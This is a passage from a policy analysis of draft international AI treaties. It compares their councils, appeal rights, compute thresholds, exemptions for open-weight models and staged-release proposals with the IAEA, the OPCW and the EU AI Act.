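Kenya would have a somewhat better chance of approval under the If Anyone Builds It draft. No American or Chinese official could stop the run alone. If the agency kept extending its 30-day review, Kenya could appeal to the agency's head or its council, but the draft provides no similar appeal against a refusal.

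### Governments without a vote

The Hindustan Times editorial on the July letter argues that the real question is "who gets to write the rules", and how those rules will affect small companies and "countries trying to build without permission". That question applies directly to a council of two, although the editorial was not discussing a treaty.

Under the MIRI draft, other members of the agreement would have some say. Each would send a representative to the Research Controls division, but the draft doesn't explain how the representatives would make decisions, and either council member could veto those decisions. Members could also recommend amendments at a review conference every three years, but the council "is not obligated to adopt" them.

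Under Article XIV, the council could amend the agreement by itself, and an amendment would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed. The United States and China could therefore impose a duty on Kenya that it never accepted. Kenya could leave, but only after 12 months' notice and after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters. Even after it left, the remaining members could attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

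The NPT is unequal too, but an amendment to it binds only the states that ratify it. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a single member can block an amendment. The complaint about votes is therefore fair against the MIRI draft but much weaker against the If Anyone Builds It draft.

### Experts who disagree

A technical body would often have to guess, though it might seem more neutral than two rival governments. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they call their own numbers best guesses. The If Anyone Builds It draft allows people to keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites, twice the limit the book called clearly safe.

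Experts also disagree about how much caution is appropriate. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A technical body drawn from that 38 percent would probably set stricter thresholds than one drawn from the rest, even if both had the same evidence.

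The technical body's judgment would matter more under a release limit than under a training cap. Inspectors can estimate a training run's FLOP from its code and hardware, but a limit based on dangerous capabilities requires testers to choose the tests and decide what result is too dangerous. The MIRI draft already lets the technical body test models, but the details stay secret unless the Director-General thinks releasing them may reduce the risk of extinction. Publishing a test about biological weapons could be dangerous, but a developer can't show that a test was flawed without seeing it.

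Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2023 that companies or ambitious people could capture a national licensing agency. The same concern applies to a treaty's technical body, which states could also capture. Most people who understand frontier training work for a few laboratories, so the body would have to hire many of its staff from them, and some would hope to go back. It would also depend on the United States and China, whose officials would approve training runs and whose governments would fund its regular budget.

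A powerful contributor can help force out the head of an international organisation. In 2002 the United States, the largest funder of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), campaigned to remove the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani. American officials accused him of mismanagement. He believed they wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent inspectors there before the war. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A year later an international tribunal for employment disputes ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he didn't get his job back.

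The MIRI draft would give a Director-General more protection in one way, because the United States and China would both have to agree to a dismissal. The safest way to keep the job would still be to please both countries, and neither has much reason to care about a nonprofit in Nairobi.

### How existing bodies decide

Scher and colleagues write that their council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", presumably meaning the IAEA's board, since the NPT has none. The IAEA's board has 35 members and only slightly resembles their council.

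| Body | Who votes | What experts decide | How to challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's council | The United States and China, by consensus | Thresholds, methods and research bans, subject to either country's veto | A government can ask the same council for help |
| If Anyone Builds It's council | 15 states, mostly by majority | Proposed changes to the rules, and emergency changes for 30 days | A government can ask the same council for help, or appeal against delays |
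| IAEA Board | 35 states, mostly by majority | Inspectors report what they find, and the Board judges compliance | A government can take some disputes to arbitration |
| OPCW council | 41 states, by two-thirds on matters of substance | Inspectors report facts, and a board of scientists gives advice | Governments can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice if both agree |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No states vote on its findings | 40 experts assess the evidence but can't set rules | It makes no binding decisions |

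Voting rules strongly affect what an international body can decide. In June 2025 the IAEA Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. China voted against, and under the MIRI draft's consensus rule it alone could have blocked a similar finding.

The difference is even greater for surprise inspections, which Scher and colleagues modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW council vote to stop it, but the MIRI draft requires both the United States and China to agree. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own secret data center, leaving the other to rely on its spies to detect violations.

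The UN panel avoids the problem of expert rule because its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. Drawing on the experience of climate change, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step toward collective action. Such a panel could tell governments how dangerous a model is, but someone else would still have to decide whether its developer may publish it.

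None of the existing bodies in the table offers a good precedent for the Nairobi nonprofit's appeal. The IAEA and the OPCW mainly judge governments, which can defend themselves through diplomacy, but the MIRI draft's inspectors would rule on individual projects, as a national licensing office does. No open-source critic appears to have objected to a treaty draft for lacking an appeal, but *Bernstein* suggests how one could. In that case the Ninth Circuit found two faults, unchecked discretion and no court review, and the MIRI draft has both.

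### Why the drafters want a small council

Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to approve each change. A better algorithm could make the old thresholds unsafe within weeks, and a conference of 190 states might not agree on new ones in time. They set deadlines of hours or days for settling disputes, partly so that a frightened government will wait for a ruling before attacking a data center.

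Scher and colleagues also think that a state's power over the agreement should match its power over AI. The United States and China lead the field and have the intelligence services and economic weight to make others comply. An agreement would fail if either refused to join. Scher and colleagues expect negotiations to bring in other states with significant power or leverage over AI, and they don't insist that the two countries decide alone.

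The enforcement argument is a persuasive reason to give the United States and China a large role. The speed argument is weaker, because two rivals with vetoes can deadlock more easily than 15 countries that vote. The If Anyone Builds It draft allows 24 hours to seek consensus on a threshold change, followed by a majority vote. If U.S.-China relations broke down, its council could still act, but the council in the MIRI draft could not. Large powers sometimes accept the risk of losing a vote. The United States and China both belong to the IAEA and the OPCW, where neither has a veto, although those bodies can't cap either country's most valuable industry.

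Neither argument explains why a refused developer should have no appeal. An emergency ban has to come quickly, but a refusal already prevents the training run, so a reviewer could spend two months on an appeal without endangering anyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that "overzealous actors" might impose misguided restrictions, so they want major changes to the agreement reviewed carefully. An overzealous inspector could also wrongly refuse a single project.

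### What would make the decisions fairer

The easiest improvement would be to publish the criteria for approving a model. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating frontier models, along with meaningful participation across regions. NYU CIC wrote it for a UN dialogue that first met in Geneva in July 2026. All 193 member states took part, alongside companies, civil society and academics, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A forum of that size would be too large to judge applications well, but it could debate the standards for judging them. The published criteria could name the capabilities that lead to a refusal, though some dangerous test questions would have to stay secret.

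ICT4Peace (2026) would leave more decisions to national regulators. It compares AI to banking, where each country supervises its own banks, but governments agreed after the 2008 financial crisis on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. By analogy, Kenya's regulator would handle the Nairobi application, and international standards would cover only the most powerful models. This would suit a release limit with a high threshold. But one careless regulator could let a developer publish a dangerous model to the whole world, so other governments would want some power to intervene.

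Open-source developers could also have seats of their own, although neither of the two detailed drafts includes any. The International Labour Organization provides a precedent. Each country sends four delegates to its yearly conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes separately. A similar arrangement for AI would need a rule for who counts as an open-source representative. Nvidia and a volunteer who adapts models at home both defend open weights, but their interests differ, and Nvidia has more money to campaign for the seat.

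The European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951, may be the best precedent for requiring a regulator to give reasons and allowing companies to appeal. Its executive, the High Authority, could give companies binding orders, but it had to state its reasons, and companies could challenge the orders in the Community's court. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, won such a challenge in 1958 because the High Authority had delegated too much discretion to outside bodies. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* borrows the Community's streamlined decision-making. Drafters who want that speed could also include a court to hear appeals.

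The United States and China might refuse to submit to a court, especially if a case turned on secret intelligence. The UN Security Council faced a similar problem with its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, whose assets every country must freeze. Originally, people on the list had no independent reviewer. After courts in Europe objected, the council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to examine their cases. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep it or the Security Council overrules the recommendation.

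An AI agreement could apply the same rule to refusals. A reviewer with access to the secret evidence would examine the Nairobi application, and a recommendation to approve it would stand unless the United States and China both voted to overrule it. The two countries could still block a model they both considered dangerous, but a single inspector could no longer block one without giving a reason. The reviewer could also examine emergency bans and prevent the Director-General from renewing one after thirty days without new evidence.

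## Which objections do the drafts answer with exemptions and licences?

The drafts would let many developers work without permission, so a right of appeal would help only the rest. The drafts make up to six kinds of concession: freedom below a threshold, permits in a middle band, exemptions for safe or narrow uses, tolerance of weights that are already public, access for researchers, and gradual introduction of the rules. None applies specifically to open-source developers, who would benefit only if their models qualified.

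### Small runs and middle-sized ones

Article IV(3) of the MIRI draft lets anyone train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without oversight or approval. Article V(2) lets owners keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

Article IV(2) requires a permit for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The draft mentions no fee for applicants. The technical body would approve a set of small changes in advance, so a developer who adjusts the training procedure partway through wouldn't have to reapply. The developer must disclose all the code and data to officials. A company that regards these as trade secrets would dislike this, but it would be little burden to a group like EleutherAI or Ai2, which publishes them anyway.

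Miotti's draft sets a lower threshold for exemption, imposing no duties below 10^21 FLOP. Its middle band, from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, is vaguer because each government would define for itself the safeguards that Article II(2) requires. Article XI also lets governments add stricter rules based on a model's capabilities, number of weights or field of use. A country could therefore obey the treaty while forbidding its developers to publish anything.

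ControlAI proposes that national regulators license frontier developers and require a training licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. *A Narrow Path* combines the licences with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. The regulators would have to ensure that licensed models are safe "before, during, and after development". An open developer cannot promise to keep monitoring its model after launch, as a closed company can, so the licence could exclude open releases without explicitly banning them.

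An earlier proposal from the Future of Life Institute (2023) also used licensing tiers. Harmless systems, such as a program that only plays chess, would face no requirements. A model with early signs of dangerous abilities would need registration before training and safety audits before deployment. The next tier would begin at 10^26 FLOP. These thresholds are much more permissive than the MIRI draft's, but national authorities would be responsible for the audits "wherever the model can be used". People can use a model with published weights everywhere, so its developer might need audits from almost every country, while a company that keeps its weights private could launch in one country at a time.

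### Exemptions for safe uses

Under Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft, the technical body can exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. Exempt projects could train above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or would be presumed approved in the middle band. Article VIII(2) makes a similar exception for research and encourages work on drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots built for specific tasks.

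These exemptions suit a hospital better than an open-source developer. Suppose a group of hospitals gets permission to train a model on medical scans with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and wants to publish the weights. Anyone who downloaded them could retrain the model for another purpose, using up to 10^22 FLOP without approval. Officials would therefore have good reason to make the exemption conditional on keeping the weights private. The draft neither requires nor forbids such a condition, so the clause meant to loosen the cap might become the draft's first real limit on releases.

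Exemptions for specific uses also conflict with open-source licensing. OSI's definition of open-source AI requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. A developer whose exemption covers only medicine can't grant that freedom without breaking the exemption's terms.

Safety researchers might benefit more. A team that wanted to repeat the *Deep Ignorance* experiment on a model above the cap could apply under the exemption for safety evaluations, but it would have to persuade officials that training a new model counts as evaluating one, which is far from certain.

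Miotti's draft has no exemption for safe uses or for research. Article VI would have a future agency study powerful systems but gives outside scientists no role.

### Old weights, researchers and the timetable

The MIRI draft's most valuable concession to open-source developers is that it allows models that are already public. Under Articles II(7) and IV(1), people could keep using these models and train them further within the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Miotti's draft would ban these models.

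Neither draft gives researchers a right to study closed models. Article XIII of the MIRI draft, on testing, doesn't mention universities. The tests are meant to inform changes to the thresholds, which could help developers if a threshold proved too strict. However, the draft makes thresholds easier to tighten than to loosen, because the Director-General's emergency power will almost always be used to lower a limit, and a proposal to raise one has no similar shortcut.

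The last concession is to phase in the limits over time. Appendix C of the MIRI draft describes a six-stage path, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In the second stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems, leaving out weights and algorithms, and would create ways for other countries to share resources. The cap would take effect in the fourth stage. Scher and colleagues also consider collecting chips in steps, with data centers above 100,000 H100s declared in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would give small owners more time to prepare but also give governments more time to hide chips.

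If the coalition introduces a cap slowly and lets older models stay legal, anyone who expects the cap in two years has a reason to train as large a model as possible before then. Open-source developers might welcome this, but it would leave stronger models in circulation than if the coalition had acted without warning.

Scher and colleagues also list conditions under which governments might end the halt, including a long record of success in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and "strong misuse and proliferation controls". Publishing weights is the clearest example of proliferation, so developers might not be free to publish the strongest models even after the halt ends.

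### Three models under the rules

Developers usually estimate training computation by multiplying three numbers:

training FLOP = 6 × weights × training tokens.

In training, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure that Scher and colleagues cite.

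The drafts treat three models of different sizes as follows:

| Model | Training FLOP | MIRI draft | Miotti's draft | ControlAI's training licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^21 | Free | Must show safeguards | Not needed |
| 7 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | Needs approval | Must show safeguards | Not needed |
| 70 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Banned | Banned | Not needed |

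The last column is based only on computation. ControlAI would also regulate models by their scores on tests of general intelligence, which might cover the largest of the three. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website gives the same results as the MIRI draft because it uses the same thresholds.

Sixteen H100s could train the small model in about four and a half days. Under the MIRI draft, the model's developer could publish the weights, data and code, unless the code contained a training method that counted as Banned Research. Under Miotti's draft, the developer could avoid regulation only by cutting the training data to about 167 billion tokens, a sixth of the original amount.

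Meta's Llama 2 7B, published in 2023, was the size of the middle model. Under the MIRI draft, a developer who got approval to train its equivalent could publish the weights. Officials could ask for copies during and after training, test them, and pause the run if they saw worrying behavior. The draft doesn't let them stop the publication of a finished model, even one that fails a test. Officials who feared this would have to refuse the run at the start, and they would probably refuse some runs because they had no narrower way to keep the model private.

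The developer could avoid the permit by using about 238 billion tokens, an eighth of the planned amount, but the model would be much weaker.

Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens and published it in 2024. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could train another model on this scale, so there would be no new ones to publish. With a permit, a developer could train a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens, or one with 11 billion weights on the full 15 trillion.

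The developer might do better to start from the old model. Anyone who has Llama 3 70B could train it further on up to 24 billion tokens without approval, or up to 238 billion with it. The attackers in *Deep Ignorance* retrained their models on only 305 million tokens. Without approval, the developer could therefore adapt the old model to a language or a profession and publish the result, but probably could not bring it up to the level of much newer models.

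### Which objections have a clause

The next table compares the main objections with the three drafts that have treaty wording. An objection is "answered" if a provision removes it, "partly answered" if a provision reduces it, and "not addressed" if no provision does either.

| Objection | MIRI draft | If Anyone Builds It draft | Miotti's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developers may carry on training | Answered: Article IV(1) caps everyone | Answered: same cap for everyone | Answered: Article II(1) caps everyone |
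| People lose models they already have | Answered: Article IV(1) restricts only training | Answered: no ban on use | Not addressed: Article II(1) bans possession and use |
| Compliance costs small developers most | Partly answered: free below 10^22 FLOP, Article IV(3) | Partly answered: same free band, and silence counts as approval | Partly answered: free below 10^21 FLOP, Article II(3) |
| Nobody has shown enough danger | Partly answered: tests can change the thresholds, Article XIII(1) | Partly answered: the council can change the cap | Partly answered: yearly review, Article III(2) |
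| States become haves and have-nots | Partly answered: members can normally buy chips, Article VI(4) | Partly answered: every member votes in the yearly conference | Partly answered: promise to share benefits, Article VII |
| Research suffers | Partly answered: Articles IV(3), IV(4) and VIII(2) | Partly answered: small runs are free, but research limits are broader | Not addressed: no research exemption |
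| Limits restrict speech | Not addressed: Article VIII(4) bans publishing some research | Not addressed: similar research ban | Not addressed: Article II(1) bans transferring models |
| Enforcement requires surveillance | Partly answered: small clusters stay unmonitored, Article V(2) | Partly answered: same hardware limit | Partly answered: reporting covers large concentrations of chips, Article V(2), but rules cover users too |
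| An unaccountable body decides | Not addressed for developers: Article XI hears only governments | Partly answered: deadline and appeals against delay | Not addressed: Article VI leaves the agency to later talks |

The drafts fully answer only two objections. The first answer relies on capping everyone's training, so it would no longer hold if governments replaced the cap with a limit on releases alone. The second comes from regulating training instead of use, and a release limit could keep it by applying only to new publications.

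The drafts' partial answers to these objections differ widely. Miotti's yearly review may not reassure anyone who doubts the danger, because he expects the thresholds to go down, according to his summary. His Article VII commits governments only to "collaborate in good-faith" on sharing benefits. By contrast, the MIRI draft's 16-chip allowance would protect nearly all private individuals from the day the agreement began.

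No draft has a clause on free speech. American negotiators could easily add one, for example by requiring each country to apply the research limits in a way that complies with its own constitution. But China might see this as a way for American researchers to keep publishing.

### Europe's exemption for open models

National and regional laws address open models more directly. IEEE Spectrum reported that the European Union agreed to partially exempt them from its AI Act after a confrontation with member governments in December 2023.

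The act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer normally has to keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They lose the exemption if they charge for the model.

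The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Both open and closed developers must then test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An open developer will have trouble reporting incidents that happen on other people's computers, and can hardly protect weights from theft after publishing them.

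The EU AI Act does not forbid publishing models on either side of its threshold. Of the three worked cases, the two smaller models would have none of the act's duties for general-purpose models, because the European Commission's guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose only above 10^23 FLOP. The 70-billion-weight model, which the MIRI draft would ban, could use the act's open-source exemption. The two texts differ because the EU wanted to manage the risks of models in use, while the MIRI draft is meant to prevent a more dangerous kind of model from being built.

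Treaty drafters could still copy two of the EU's provisions. The first gives a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP the right to present evidence to the Commission that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The MIRI draft gives the developer of a model above its cap no similar right, though officials may grant an exemption.

The second comes from the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. The code waives its security commitments for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. A release limit could likewise exempt every model weaker than the best one already available for download. Developers could then publish useful models at every size without adding much danger. But if somebody leaked a strong model or published one outside the treaty, the exemption would immediately cover every model weaker than that one. Drafters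 would have to choose between accepting this and banning models that add nothing to what people can already get.

### Release on a schedule

A treaty could also delay releases instead of forbidding them. The Manhattan Institute has proposed an American version, in which the leading laboratories would get antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled open releases after independent risk evaluations. The laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including foreign companies that distill their models.

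The proposal responds to a complaint that exemptions don't address. American companies publish open models too irregularly for businesses to plan around the next one, so businesses turn to Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5 percent. The institute concedes that the plan has a narrow target. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without revealing the laboratories' commercial secrets.

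The earlier *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, from the University of Cambridge research programme AI:FAR, describes a system much like a patent. A developer trains a specialized model under external audit and then has a period of exclusive use. When the period ends, independent auditors reassess the model in light of how society has changed. If it passes, the developer or someone else publishes it as open source. If it fails, a national body or an international consortium takes it over and operates it safely.

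The second audit is a good idea because a model's danger depends partly on the world around it. A model that can find flaws in hospital software is much less dangerous after the hospitals have fixed them. The blueprint also handles failed audits better than the Manhattan Institute's published summary, which makes release depend on passing but doesn't say what happens to a model that never passes.

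Both designs need a reward that developers can't get otherwise. The Manhattan Institute proposes protection from antitrust law, which a treaty can't easily grant, and AI:FAR proposes a period of exclusive use. A treaty like MIRI's could use its exemptions as the reward. A company allowed to train a medical model above the cap would have to publish it after a set period if a second audit found it safe. The fixed date and the audit would replace an official's unwritten condition of secrecy.

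The length of the delay would matter most under a release limit. AISI estimates that open models already trail by four to seven months in cyber capability. If a treaty held every frontier model back for twelve months, users of open models would be further behind than without a treaty, though they could count on the next release. With a six-month delay, they would lose little, and defenders would gain a fixed period to prepare.

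A treaty might also make governments less eager for releases. The Manhattan Institute wants American models to become the foundation other countries build on, but a country that no longer had to compete with Chinese releases would have less reason to demand American ones.

For researchers, *Position* (2025) proposes a smaller obligation. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model would also have to publish an "analog", a small model distilled from the large one and trained with the same data and objectives. Outsiders could look for faults in the analog and test remedies that the laboratory could then apply to the original. This obligation would suit a release limit well, since most analogs would be small enough to publish and would be replaced with each new frontier model. Analogs would help less with abilities that appear only in the largest models, and laboratories that worry about distillation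 would object to publishing distilled versions of their own models.

All of these designs depend on a trusted test. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly, and it found that safety practices differ significantly between developers and between countries. If a treaty promised release after a test, its parties would have to write that standard before any model could be released this way.

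### Thresholds that can fall

Open-source advocates have mostly judged such concessions in national laws, not treaties, and many are unimpressed. The guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that exemptions for small models create a "regulatory cliff". Developers are exempt below the threshold, but once open models cross it, as the essay says they have in the EU, developers face uncertain liability and have no clear way to comply.

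A treaty threshold could also be lowered to cover models that were previously exempt. If the coalition cut the MIRI draft's limits by a factor of three each year to keep up with better algorithms, the small model in the worked example would need a permit within six months, and the middle model would be illegal after a little more than two years. The exemption for small models is therefore secure only if the draft's research ban prevents such improvements in algorithms, and that ban is the part of the draft that open-source developers have most reason to oppose.

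Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives another reason why a threshold might not last. A system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and on the computing power used to run it. A model below the threshold could therefore become more dangerous without further training, and officials would be under pressure to lower the threshold. The paper favours regulating the largest AI developers as companies. That would leave small open-source groups almost entirely unregulated, but it would suit a treaty poorly, because a small group's release can spread a dangerous model as widely as a large company's.

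Drafters could reduce the uncertainty by promising that any legally published model will stay legal even if the threshold later falls, and by giving a year's notice of changes except in emergencies. The first promise would be a small concession, since the MIRI draft already tolerates published models.

### Permits and discretion

AI Frontiers also argues that closed developers can comply with licences more easily because they control who uses their models. The price of a permit also matters for small groups. Training the middle model in the worked example would take about 24,000 hours on one H100, or roughly $60,000 at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. Even a modest bill for lawyers, paperwork and a move to a monitored site could double the cost of the project.

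A simple remedy would be to let developers who publish their code and data file a short form, since officials would have less to uncover. American advocates of licensing have also proposed a fast track for models that cross a threshold but are clearly harmless. Neither of the detailed drafts includes a fast track, although the MIRI draft's presumption of approval could develop into one.

The objection to official discretion is harder to answer with another exemption, because officials can refuse or withdraw that too. *Model Panic*, from the free-market R Street Institute in Washington, predicts that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi won't commit to technology that officials can turn off "through bureaucratic creativity". It criticizes American access rules, but Article IV(4) would give a Director-General similar discretion, subject to vetoes.

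Some licences would control the use of models as well as their training. Keep the Future Human, by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes chips that run only a licensed amount of computation before they need new permission. If the amounts were small, an authority could turn a model off by withholding the next licence. A person who had downloaded the weights would then depend on the authority almost as much as a subscriber depends on a company, and would lose the main benefit of owning a copy. Another idea in the plan is more welcome for open-source developers. Chips would produce mathematical proof of which code, data and computation went into a model, so a developer would depend less on an inspector's opinion.

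### Tests that advocates accept

AI Frontiers rejects licensing but would, if necessary, let governments require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with a body such as AISI or CAISI, and document how they weighed the risks. This goes further than the voluntary American framework, which leaves out open models. It is close to the Manhattan Institute's plan, and the two proposals could use the same laboratories and tests.

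The Manhattan Institute and AI Frontiers disagree about what should happen when a model does badly in an evaluation. The Manhattan Institute would block its release until it passed. AI Frontiers would require the developer to document a "considered release decision", and would allow restrictions only if the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it by less burdensome means. It would not give the evaluator a veto. Evaluation without a veto is enough for a model with ordinary faults, because users can compare the model with the published results before they download it. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, publishing the results would inform the public of the danger without preventing it, so drafters worried about irreversible harm are unlikely to accept an evaluation that can't stop a release.
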